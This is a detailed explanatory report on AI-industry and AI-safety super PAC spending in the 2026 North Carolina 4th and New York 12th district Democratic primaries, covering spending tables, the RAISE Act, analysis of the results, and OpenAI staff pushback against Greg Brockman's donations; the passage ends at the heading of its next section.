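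According to ixbt.com, Public First plans to make AI a leading issue in the 2028 presidential race and to intervene in elections for Congress, governor, attorney general and state legislatures. Leading the Future still had $30 million in the bank when the plans became public.

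## North Carolina, March 2026: advertisements that did not mention AI

On 3 March 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee won the Democratic primary in North Carolina's 4th congressional district by 1,171 votes. In the last ten days of the campaign, Jobs and Democracy, the Public First network's super PAC for Democrats, spent about $1.6 million to help her. That was close to half of what all pro-safety super PACs had spent on all races by about 10 April, which Transformer put at $3.56 million.

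The district covers Durham and Orange counties and parts of two others. It leans so far left that the primary effectively decides who wins the seat, and Foushee won in November with 79 percent of the vote. She was 69, had served two terms and described herself as a quiet worker. WUNC's *Will Triangle Democrats oust their member of Congress this primary?* (2026) reports that her challenger, Nida Allam, was a 32-year-old Durham County commissioner and the first Muslim woman to hold elected office in the state. Senator Bernie Sanders supported Allam, while the governor and most of the party establishment supported Foushee.

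Allam and Foushee both called themselves progressives. Allam wanted to abolish Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and Foushee wanted to defund its detention and monitoring of immigrants. Allam called Israel's war in Gaza a genocide. Foushee did not use that word, but she had backed a bill to stop sending Israel offensive weapons.

*March 03, 2026 Primary Election Results by Contest* (North Carolina State Board of Elections, 2026) lists 61,776 votes for Foushee, 60,605 for Allam and 3,274 for a third candidate, Mary Patterson. Foushee led by 0.93 percentage points, and the loser is entitled to a recount when the margin is one point or less. Allam said on election night that she would ask for a recount but conceded the next day (Zhu, 2026, *Allam concedes tight NC-04 Democratic primary to Foushee*). The state board certified the result on 25 March.

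### The money on each side

Until the last ten days of the campaign, Allam had far more outside help than Foushee. Most of it came from American Priorities, a new super PAC that aimed to counter pro-Israel spending in Democratic primaries. Jobs and Democracy then bought about $270,000 of advertising over the weekend of 21 February and kept buying. *Last-minute money boosts Allam in NC-04 Dem primary, but Foushee holds edge* (Leslie and Kingdollar, 2026) reports that outside groups had spent $4,468,582 by 2 March, a record for a primary in the state, and that 53 percent of it was for Foushee.

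The table adds figures from Roll Call's *North Carolina primary becomes an early test for Democrats* (2026), Sludge (2026) and The American Prospect, along with television purchases that the 9th Street Journal (2026) found in federal broadcasting records. Amounts marked "at least" are incomplete.

| Group | Candidate | Amount | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | Foushee | About $1.6 million | Public First network |
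| Article One | Foushee | $600,000 | New super PAC with links to a donor to pro-Israel groups |
| Rolling Sea Action Fund | Foushee | At least $50,000 | Affiliated with the Congressional Black Caucus |
| American Priorities | Allam | About $1.1 million | Opposes pro-Israel spending |
| Leaders We Deserve | Allam | At least $276,000 | Activist David Hogg's group for young candidates |
| Working Families Party | Allam | At least $94,000 | Progressive party |
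| Indian American Impact Fund | Allam | At least $50,000 | Supports Asian American candidates |

Jobs and Democracy supplied about two-thirds of the outside money for Foushee. It spent nearly twice as much as her own campaign, which reported spending $879,000 through March.

When Foushee first beat Allam four years earlier, Sam Bankman-Fried's Protect Our Future and two pro-Israel groups put nearly $2.7 million into advertisements for Foushee, according to The Assembly's *Buying a Blue Seat*. In August 2025, Foushee announced that she would take no more money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the main pro-Israel lobby. Allam's supporters suspected that Article One was a way around that promise.

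### Why Public First chose Foushee

In December 2025, Foushee became one of three co-chairs of the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which was to develop the party's position on AI. INDY Week, a local newspaper, called this the likely reason for the spending. Public First also paid for about $300,000 of advertising about Josh Gottheimer, another co-chair. The American Prospect wrote that two of the three people leading the party's work on AI regulation were benefiting from a group backed by an AI company, which at least suggested a conflict of interest.

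Democrats were in the minority, so their commission could not pass a law, but it could influence which federal rules the party would accept and whether the party would give up state laws to get them. A group that expected a fight over preemption therefore had good reason to spend money on keeping a friendly co-chair in Congress.

Foushee was less clearly the better candidate for someone who wanted to restrain AI companies. Allam supported a federal moratorium on new data centres. Foushee would have let local communities decide until the federal government issued guidelines (John 2026, *Democratic challengers say incumbents aren’t fighting hard enough*). A national moratorium would probably slow AI development far more than a transparency law would, and it would hurt Anthropic along with its rivals. But it would not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities, and such testing is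 closer to what Public First wanted.

Public First was also choosing between a member of Congress who already worked on AI policy and a challenger who might never do so. Groups that lobby Congress usually prefer the incumbent when faced with that choice.

### How Allam used the AI money against Foushee

The district had its own dispute about AI, over a very large data centre that a developer had proposed near the town of Apex. Hundreds of residents were organising against it, and they sent the candidates an open letter asking them to oppose the project and refuse help from the AI industry's super PACs. Both candidates opposed the data centre, but only Foushee was benefiting from an AI super PAC.

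Allam held a press conference in Apex the weekend Jobs and Democracy's advertisements began. She called higher electricity prices near data centres "an AI tax on our power" and argued that the companies had entered the race to clean up their image. She said of the super PAC's name, "they think we can't see right through it, but we do." She claimed in her concession statement, quoted in TAG24's *Nida Allam sends warning to Democratic Party*, that the "AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress."

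Foushee was the incumbent, and the group that helped her keep her seat wanted more regulation of AI. Allam's attack omitted the difference between Public First and Leading the Future. Few voters would have known about that difference, though, and they could not have learned it from the name Jobs and Democracy.

Foushee mostly answered by pointing to her record. When Allam criticised her donations from defence and drug companies, Foushee challenged her to find a vote that the money had influenced. Her campaign did not respond when The American Prospect asked about Jobs and Democracy. On 26 February, while the advertisements were running, her office's statement *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (2026) called reports that Anthropic was retreating from safety commitments "deeply troubling". The statement also defended Anthropic against the Pentagon, so it is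 weak evidence of her independence from the company, but a politician anxious to please Anthropic could have left the criticism out.

She also attacked Allam's donors. INDY Week reports that she criticised Leaders We Deserve for taking money from a billionaire technology investor, whom the newspaper calls Roy Conway. This is almost certainly Ron Conway, one of Leading the Future's first backers. If so, Allam, who was campaigning against AI money, had indirect help from a donor to the accelerationist side.

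Public First generally answered such attacks with the headline on Jobs and Democracy's website, "Supporting Democrats who put people before Big Tech." The restriction on Anthropic's gift, which was still secret, would have been a better answer. Disclosing it in February would have weakened Allam's attack but also prompted reporters to ask whose money was paying for the advertisements.

### Why the advertisements left AI out

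Local reporters covered the cost of the advertisements for Foushee in more detail than their content. Her campaign published what it wanted outside groups to say in a "red box", a section of a candidate's website with messages for super PACs to copy. Shortly before the primary, it attacked the "dark money" behind Allam and said that Foushee was taking on big corporations and "can't be bought". A super PAC backing Foushee had not yet disclosed its own donors, which made this message awkward for it to copy.

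Most of the AI networks' election advertisements that spring did not mention AI, as the Texas Tribune (2026) found when it examined both sides' spending in Texas. Leading the Future's "MAGA warrior" advertisement for Chris Gober mentioned technology and China only in passing. The network's advertisement for Jessica Steinmann, another Republican, listed "American innovation" alongside support for the police and a lower cost of living.

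Two weeks after the North Carolina vote, AI and cryptocurrency groups advertised to Illinois Democrats, mostly promising to fight Trump and support liberal policies. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, reports that their advertisements and flyers only occasionally alluded to the industries funding them. In one Illinois district, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $1 million supporting the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., and Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million opposing him. The two groups disagreed about AI but largely did not tell voters about the disagreement.

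The simplest explanation for why the advertisements did not mention AI is that a super PAC talks about whatever will win votes. Democrats in Durham were arguing about ICE, Gaza and how hard to fight Trump. A thirty-second advertisement about audits of large AI models would have addressed an issue few of them were considering.

The Texas Tribune also connects the omission of AI to polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres nearby. That explains Leading the Future's choice well, since it was asking people to elect allies of an industry they distrusted. It is a weaker explanation for Public First, which believed its position was popular. In this district, though, mentioning AI would have reminded voters of the Apex data centre, on which Allam had the tougher position, and encouraged them to ask who had paid for the advertisement.

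The precedent was Fairshake's campaign for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. According to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins (digital tokens that usually track the dollar) and made progress on a wider bill that crypto companies wanted.

The method works because politicians can see who paid for an advertisement even if it never mentions AI. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, which studies money in politics, told the Texas Tribune that after such spending, policymakers will probably listen to an industry and "may be afraid of making them angry".

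A group that wants to change opinion about a bill has to mention the bill's subject. Public First opened its advertisement about Gottheimer with pictures of AI-generated women and asked viewers to oppose a bill that would block state protections against AI scams, according to TelecomLive's *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz*. Leading the Future also made an exception early in its campaign against Alex Bores in New York, when it argued in an advertisement that state AI laws would "crush innovation".

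### The objection that voters are not told what the money is for

Adam Green, who co-founded a group that elects progressives, complained after the Illinois primaries that corporate money was being used to "paint corporate-backed candidates as fearless progressives". A voter who liked a candidate's promise to fight Trump might have felt differently after learning that the advertisement's sponsor wanted a particular AI law. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, thought voters were wary of AI but could not easily tell which candidates were progressive or moderate on it.

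The defense that every campaign chooses its most persuasive subject is weaker here because the name "Jobs and Democracy" gave viewers little idea of what the group wanted. Viewers know roughly what a teachers' union wants, even when its advertisements don't mention pensions. A curious voter could not have learned much more about Jobs and Democracy from the FEC. Transformer found that by early April the network's super PACs had reported $3.48 million in spending but almost nothing about their donors.

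Birnbaum (2026) reports that Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against the other network, Leading the Future. The complaint alleges that the network's two party arms sent over 90 percent of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, which concealed who ultimately received the money.

The objection is more serious for Public First because the group says it represents what the public wants on AI. If its advertisements are about something else, a victory is no evidence that voters want AI rules and gives the winner no mandate to pass them. This matters less to Leading the Future, which mainly needs members of Congress who will vote its way.

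### What a margin of 1,171 votes can show

Axios judged in *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) that the $1.6 million "likely helped" Foushee. Jobs and Democracy spent about $13 per voter. Allam would have won if 586 of Foushee's voters, fewer than one in 200 of the people who voted, had switched to her. Even a tiny effect from the group's advertisements could therefore have decided the race.

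Almost everything else that helped Foushee could also have decided the race, including Article One's $600,000 and the governor's endorsement. The margin also doesn't rule out that the AI money hurt her. The vote totals would look the same if the advertisements won her 2,000 votes and Allam's attacks on them cost her 1,000, or if the advertisements won her 1,000 and the attacks cost her 2,000. In the second case, she would have won despite her largest outside supporter.

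Comparing the race with 2022 can't show how much outside money mattered, because other things changed too. Foushee won the 2022 primary by 46 percent to 37, with about 90 percent of the outside money on her side. In 2026 her share of the outside money fell to 53 percent and her lead almost disappeared. But the legislature had redrawn the district in between. About 22 percent of Foushee's 2022 votes came from areas no longer in it, compared with about 5 percent of Allam's, according to an analysis quoted by Ballotpedia (2026). The number of candidates had also fallen from eight to three, and many Democrats had become angrier with their party's leaders.

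Foushee led by 5,019 votes among people who voted early in person, and Allam led by 4,009 among those who voted on election day. Early voting started before Jobs and Democracy's advertisements did, so if the advertisements had a strong late effect, Foushee might have done better on election day than in early voting. She did worse, which may suggest that they had no such effect. But election-day voters often differ from early voters in age and politics, and Allam's supporters added at least $278,500 over the final weekend.

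A poll taken just before the advertisements began would have helped. Public Policy Polling was surveying the district that week about the race and AI, but nobody had published the results by 25 February, and The American Prospect could not find out who had paid for it.

Public First may benefit from the result even if its advertisements changed nothing. Foushee knows it spent the most on her behalf in a race she nearly lost, and Allam's claim that the AI lobby had bought the seat may have persuaded other politicians that the money worked.

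## New York's 12th district, June 2026: the race for and against Alex Bores

On 23 June 2026, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district to fellow assembly member Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores because he wrote a state AI law. Super PACs on the safety side had spent about $19 million to support him.

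The Manhattan district is safely Democratic, so the primary decided who would replace Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after more than 30 years in Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* reports that AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, ranked the race as the second most expensive House primary on record, behind that year's Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district.

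Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade, partly at the data company Palantir. He won his Assembly seat in 2022, in a district that runs from the Upper East Side through Midtown. His local constituents and legislative record made him a much more conventional candidate than Carrick Flynn had been in Oregon.

He also ran on AI more openly than Flynn had. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, he proposed independent safety tests for the most advanced models, mandatory reporting by their developers, and emergency plans that might include a way to shut AI systems down. In April he added a plan to tax AI use, take equity in the leading AI companies, and use the proceeds to pay people who lost their jobs to AI.

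### What the RAISE Act required

Bores was the chief sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025. According to NewsGhana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate*, the bill would require large AI developers to write and follow a safety plan to prevent critical harms, and to disclose serious safety incidents. It would also bar them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The bill's approach was close to that of California's SB 1047.

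Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a weaker version. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. Hochul also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Developers still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the Utah bill that the White House opposed.

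The signed law is therefore mainly a transparency law. Even the original fines would have been small for a company earning billions of dollars a year, and the new ones are smaller. The law thus depends on developers not wanting the public and the state to learn that they ignored their own safety plans. Bores called it "the strongest AI-safety law in the country" in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*. He may well be right, though few states had passed anything comparable.

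Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Whichever of the two leading candidates won, the district would send a supporter of the law to Congress.

### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores entered the race in October 2025. On 16 November he learned that Leading the Future had made him its main target and would spend "millions" against him. About three weeks later the group raised the figure to at least $10 million. The first report of spending against him, for $118,350, reached the FEC on 10 December.

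Leading the Future presented its attack on Bores as a response to his work on the RAISE Act. When it announced its plans, it promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians who "play political games with the future of American leadership" on AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Bores wrote that the group's founders wanted to "make an example" of him. He thought his technical background was another reason for the attack, because the industry could not dismiss him as ignorant about AI.

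The plan followed Fairshake's campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown. Like Brown, Bores was an underdog. When Leading the Future entered the race, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 percent chance of winning and Lasher 61 percent. An underdog is a convenient target for a group that wants to frighten other politicians, because he will probably lose anyway and the group can take credit.

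A campaign like this could influence politicians in other districts. Bores warned that his defeat would discourage legislators across the country from working on AI, and claimed that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive districts to avoid the subject. He had an obvious interest in making his race seem important, but Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress described the strategy similarly, saying that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

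### The Palantir advertisements

One of Leading the Future's early advertisements criticised state AI laws, but its campaign soon turned to Bores's former employer, Palantir. The company supplies software to ICE, which carries out President Trump's deportations. The advertisements accused Bores of building and selling the technology that made the deportations possible, and criticised him for accepting donations from Palantir employees.

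Bores did work for Palantir, but he says he quit in 2019 over its contract with ICE. His campaign sent one of Leading the Future's affiliates a cease-and-desist letter that called the advertisements false and defamatory. Candidates' lawyers often send such letters, so this one doesn't settle who was right. The advertisements left out his stated reason for resigning, which would have changed the way many Democrats understood the accusation.

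This was an odd line of attack given Leading the Future's donors. Joe Lonsdale, a prominent backer, had co-founded Palantir. Another, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had given $25 million with his wife to Trump's super PAC. Leading the Future was again following Fairshake's method, with wealthy Trump supporters paying to tell Manhattan Democrats that Bores had helped Trump deport people.

Once safety groups had defended Bores, Leading the Future could also attack him for their support. The Verge Today quotes the network's Josh Vlasto calling Bores "bought and sold" by Anthropic. The charge was misleading about Anthropic itself, because the terms of its $20 million gift barred the money's use in federal elections. It was more accurate about Anthropic's employees, who had given to his campaign and to super PACs that supported him.

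### The money spent in Bores's defence

Safety groups were slow to respond to the spending against Bores. According to FEC filings in Transformer's tracker, Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democrats, reported spending about $2.4 million against him between 10 December and 27 March. The first reported safety spending for him was $1,332 from DREAM NYC on 13 February. Jobs and Democracy spent about $468,000 later that month but reported nothing in March. By the end of March, groups opposing Bores had outspent the outside groups supporting him by about five to one.

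More than 95 percent of the safety side's total spending came after the end of March. By 17 June, groups with some funding from Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for Bores, compared with $7.6 million from Leading the Future (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million.

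Three super PACs provided nearly all of this money. Jobs and Democracy spent more than $13 million. You Can Push Back, which Larsen funded, spent $3.3 million, and DREAM NYC spent $2.5 million. DREAM NYC's donors were AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign.

News reports gave very different totals for the race, mostly because they counted different groups.

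| Amount | What it appears to count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $8.15 million | Leading the Future's spending against Bores | Ainauten |
| About $11 million | Public First network, for Bores | West Side Spirit |
| About $12 million | Public First network, for Bores | Politico |
| More than $13 million | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores | Transformer |
| More than $18 million | Advertising by all the safety super PACs | Politico |
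| $19.26 million | All the safety super PACs, for Bores | Ainauten |
| $21.3 million | The two main networks, for and against Bores | Bot Mutiny |
| About $27 million | All AI super PACs, for and against Bores | Transformer, Rogelberg |

The two precise totals come from Ainauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The local newspaper's figure is in West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. The $21.3 million figure comes from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis of FEC records.

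The reported figures are fairly consistent. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.15 million from The Intercept's $21.3 million leaves about $13.15 million, which matches Transformer's figure for Jobs and Democracy. Adding DREAM NYC brings that to about $15.7 million, and adding Larsen's group brings it to almost $19 million. Rounding or smaller groups can explain the remaining $300,000. The lower figures for the Public First network probably come from earlier filings, since the network was still spending heavily in the final days. The Washington Examiner's "roughly $20 million" of AI money in the race probably leaves out DREAM NYC and You Can Push Back.

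Avoiding the subject of AI made less sense in this race than in North Carolina, because Bores was known mainly for his AI law and the industry's reaction to it. Public First spent about $450,000 on its first advertisements for him, which promoted transparency, safety standards and public oversight of AI.

### The result and the cost per vote

Lasher won 39.1 percent of the vote and Bores won 35.0 percent, according to the Associated Press count that Ainauten cites. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished a distant third. The other candidates included George Conway, a lawyer known for criticising Trump.

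In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. This was slightly unfair to the companies, since each said it had not paid for the advertising. But most voters would have understood the race as a rivalry between the two companies, and many reports repeated that description, perhaps because it was easy to summarise in one sentence.

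The table uses turnouts of 75,000 and 120,000, which are estimated from the margin. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, said Bores had come "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. If he meant between 3,000 and 5,000, a margin of 4.1 points implies that roughly 73,000 to 122,000 people voted.

| Spending | Measure | With 75,000 voters | With 120,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
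| $19.26 million for Bores | Per Bores vote | $734 | $459 |
| $10 million for Lasher | Per Lasher vote | $341 | $213 |
| $8.15 million against Bores | Per voter | $109 | $68 |

The $10 million for Lasher came from Stand For New York, a super PAC whose only funder was former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Regardless of turnout, Bores's outside supporters spent a little more than twice as much per vote as Lasher's did. They spent less per vote than the three committees that backed Flynn in Oregon, which spent roughly $938, and Bores came much closer to winning than Flynn did.

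Bores would have won if a little over 2 percent of voters, or between 1,500 and 2,500 people at these turnout levels, had switched from Lasher to him.

### Whether the attack worked

Leading the Future said it would keep Bores out of Congress, and it succeeded. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts the race among the network's first victories in a competitive election. The margin was small enough that the $8 million of attack advertisements decided the result if they persuaded even one voter in forty to choose Lasher over Bores.

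But Bores was an underdog before the first advertisement appeared. The day before the election, Kalshi's bettors gave Lasher a 68 percent chance and Bores 31 percent. Both men's odds had risen as other candidates' odds fell, and Bores's had risen more. Prediction markets can be wrong, but if the attack had badly damaged Bores, his odds would probably have fallen.

The attack's effect on the result is also hard to judge, because the attack prompted spending in Bores's defence. He might well have won if the safety side had still spent its $19 million and Leading the Future had not spent its $8 million. But many of his donors gave because the industry had singled him out, so without the attack they would probably have given much less, and he might have lost by more.

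The attack was also meant to frighten other politicians, but it was less successful at that. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores. Lasher wanted a national moratorium on new data centres, which Bores did not. A moratorium would limit the computing power available to every AI company, while the RAISE Act mostly requires a few of them to write reports. If Ball is right, the network spent $8 million helping to defeat Bores in favour of a critic who could do the industry more harm.

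Lasher also promised to resist government use of AI for mass surveillance and to create a national insurance programme for workers whose wages fall, both of which Leading the Future's donors would probably dislike. But he talked about AI less than Bores did, and a new member of Congress can only push a few causes. An industry that fears well-written regulation might still prefer an opponent with other priorities to one who understands AI and wants to focus on it.

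Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Vlasto's election-night statement did not name him and said that the group would keep working for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the silence about Bores as proof that the group knew it had not caused his defeat. A simpler explanation is that its strategists had noticed how much attention the attack had given Bores and did not want to give him more. By June the network had also endorsed the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, while spending millions to defeat him, so it would have had trouble explaining why it wanted him to lose.

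A person familiar with the network's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in this way. Calvin said that Leading the Future had been "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race, but that politicians did not seem to fear it by the end. Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because the safety movement had shown how much money it could raise. Kovacevich replied that people only need to spin when they don't succeed.

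Kovacevich has a point, since Carson's group had spent $13 million and lost. But Carson's argument also rests on how the race changed what legislators expect. Legislators considering an AI bill already knew that the industry might spend millions in response, and after the race they also knew that someone else might spend more in their defence. This should make the industry's threat less frightening, though probably not harmless, since few politicians want to spend seven months at the centre of a $27 million fight, even with the larger share of the money on their side.

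The threat may also have applied only to legislators who write bills. Leading the Future did not target Lasher, although he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. A cautious legislator might conclude that voting for AI regulation is safe as long as someone else writes it. If many legislators thought so, they would write fewer bills.

Doug Fiefia, the author of Utah's failed AI bill, won his race for the Utah Senate the same day after campaigning against AI super PACs. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* concluded that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic".

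### Whether the attack made Bores a contender

Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that "the backlash from their push" brought him close to winning. An observer quoted in The Verge Today also thought that Bores was not well known until the industry targeted him. Two of Bores's opponents were much better known, and Lasher had the support of Nadler's political organisation.

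Bores's single-digit polling is a poor starting point for this argument, because early polls of a crowded primary include many undecided voters and most candidates begin low. He had seven months to campaign, and a sitting legislator with a computer science degree and a signature law would have gained some support even without the attack. The order of events gives only a rough idea of how much of his rise was due to the attack.

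| Date | Evidence on Bores's position | AI money at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 10 percent chance on Kalshi | None |
| April 2026 | Nine points behind in independent polling | At the end of March, about $2.4 million against and $0.5 million for |
| May 2026 | Polls range from a lead to a deficit of four points | Safety money rising quickly |
| 22 June 2026 | 31 percent chance on Kalshi | About $8 million against and $19 million for |
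| 23 June 2026 | Lost by 4.1 points | Same |

The April polling is the best evidence for a backlash. By then Bores had faced four months of attacks with little outside help, yet he was within nine points of the favourite. The publicity from the attacks may have helped him. Leading the Future's threat produced national news coverage, much of it sympathetic, that an assembly member running for Congress could not normally get. Bores took advantage of it by writing articles about being the industry's chief target.

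Bores's further gains came at the same time as the AI safety money. In May, polls had the two men almost level, and The Verge Today described them as "neck-and-neck" in an Emerson College survey published on 21 May. A backlash against Leading the Future could explain the gains, but so could advertising for Bores, and it is impossible to tell from the polls how much each contributed.

Bores stopped gaining after May. He lost by about the same margin as in his worst May poll, even though much of the money for him arrived in the last weeks. The final advertisements may have done little because most Democrats had already heard a lot about him. They may also have offset Bloomberg's spending for Lasher, in which case Bores would have done worse without them. Either way, there is no sign that the largest part of the safety side's spending won him new voters on balance.

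The backlash among donors is much easier to see. Before Leading the Future's campaign, Public First had hardly any visible money, and Bores was one of several little-known candidates in a race for a safe seat. By June, three super PACs had spent $19 million to support him. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, an NPR report, also describes the attack as prompting groups linked to Anthropic to intervene. The attack hurt Leading the Future mostly by provoking wealthy people who already cared about AI safety, and perhaps also by provoking ordinary voters.

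In Oregon, people had used "backlash" to mean voters' supposed resentment of the money spent *for* a candidate. The same resentment could have hurt Bores, who benefited from more AI money than anyone else in the race. Leading the Future tried to encourage it by claiming that Anthropic had bought him. Unlike Flynn, Bores could answer that the industry had attacked him first.

Four months later Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That is probably true among politicians and reporters, but it is less clear whether the spending changed what voters cared about. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen faster than any other but still ranked 29th.

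### Lasher's endorsements and Bloomberg's money

AI does not seem to have been the main issue in the race. Lasher had worked for Nadler and had been Governor Hochul's director of policy, and both endorsed him. Nadler had represented the district for decades, so his endorsement gave Democrats a reason to trust Lasher in a field of candidates who agreed on most things.

The candidates gave voters few other ways to choose between them. Bores, Lasher, Schlossberg and Conway all declined to call Israel's war in Gaza a genocide, and only Schlossberg opposed selling weapons to Israel. Zohran Mamdani, the city's left-wing mayor, endorsed nobody. Primaries often pit a party's left against its establishment, as in North Carolina, but this one was mostly about the candidates themselves, which usually favours the one with the best connections.

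Outside spending on the two sides was nearly equal once Bloomberg's money is counted. AI safety groups spent $19.3 million for Bores, while Bloomberg and Leading the Future together spent about $18.2 million to help Lasher or hurt Bores. Accounts of the race usually compare $19 million for Bores with $8 million against him, which leaves out Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher and makes it seem that the safety groups lost with more than twice their opponents' money. With spending this close, it isn't surprising that Lasher won, since he had the stronger endorsements.

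This explanation accounts well for Lasher's victory but less well for his narrow margin. If endorsements alone had decided the race, Bores, an assembly member whom bettors had given a one-in-ten chance, would not have finished four points behind Nadler's chosen successor and well ahead of a member of the Kennedy family. The publicity and money from the AI fight probably turned Bores from a long shot into a close second, but Lasher's advantages were still enough for him to win.

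The result is therefore weak evidence of what Democrats think of AI regulation. Voters chose between two supporters of the RAISE Act, and in some ways the winner wanted to go further than Bores. Transformer judged that AI was "not currently a winning issue" but that opposing the industry might not be disastrous. The claim about opposing the industry seems right. The claim that AI isn't a winning issue is harder to assess, because Bores won 35 percent with AI as his signature issue and nobody knows how he would have done with a more ordinary campaign about rent and Trump.

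### Protest at OpenAI and Brockman's withdrawal

Leading the Future's campaign caused trouble for its donors, especially Brockman. He and his wife Anna had each given the network $12.5 million in 2025, according to Gizmodo, and they planned to give another $25 million in 2026. By February, some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable with the size of his political donations. Brockman defended the donations in an interview with Wired as part of OpenAI's mission, which he described as "bigger than companies" (Attack of the Fanboy, *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*). His defense made it harder for OpenAI to argue that the donations had nothing to do with the company.

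The discontent grew as the New York race went on. In May, employees confronted Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, at a meeting one of them described to Transformer as tense. They wanted the company to explain its relationship with Leading the Future. Lehane had advised on setting up the network, and people in AI policy believed he had chosen Vlasto to help run it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

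On 1 June, three weeks before the vote, OpenAI published a statement that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The company said it did not direct Leading the Future or know about its operations, and it criticised political groups that disguise who is behind their campaigns. Days later Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, admitted that one of its contractors had run anonymous accounts on X under false identities.

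The statement pleased some of the employees who had complained. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, welcomed it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that employees could now show it to congressional staff. In July, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter the network that Brockman was funding.

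Carson claimed that pressure from Public First's super PACs had made OpenAI distance itself. The employees' protests are a more direct explanation and are better documented. Public First may have contributed indirectly, because its spending helped make the Bores race a national story and gave the employees more cause for embarrassment.

OpenAI was changing its positions on AI regulation over the same months. It dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. It also suggested that the RAISE Act could be a model for federal law. Leading the Future and its nonprofit soon shifted their positions in the same direction. Andreessen Horowitz did not, and another group it backed had opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The network was therefore trying to satisfy donors who increasingly wanted different laws.

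At the end of September, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in an internal message that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes the message as reported by the New York Times, and Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, describes it as the end of the second $25 million gift.

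Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, saw the news as a victory for Democrats who had tried to make the network's money "toxic". "The pressure is working," he said. Brockman cited only the effect on his colleagues, and did not say that he had changed his mind about AI policy or that the attack on Bores was a mistake. He also left himself free to give again by saying "at this time". OpenAI's staff may have influenced him more than any politician did, because the company competes for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about AI safety and could easily work elsewhere.

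The withdrawal left the Brockmans' contributions to Leading the Future at $25 million, half the $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A second $25 million would have made the two contributions equal. The withdrawal also meant that the donor closest to OpenAI's new position had stopped giving.

Ron Conway, one of the first investors to back the network, also went unmentioned in June accounts of its backers by Transformer and by Brown and colleagues. Both accounts named only a few donors, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had broken with the group.

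On 31 October, Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) said that a network once called a "death star" for candidates who opposed the industry now seemed to be "flickering out". But Leading the Future still reported $34 million in cash in the last weeks of the campaign, more than four times what it had spent against Bores.

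## Safety money in Republican races

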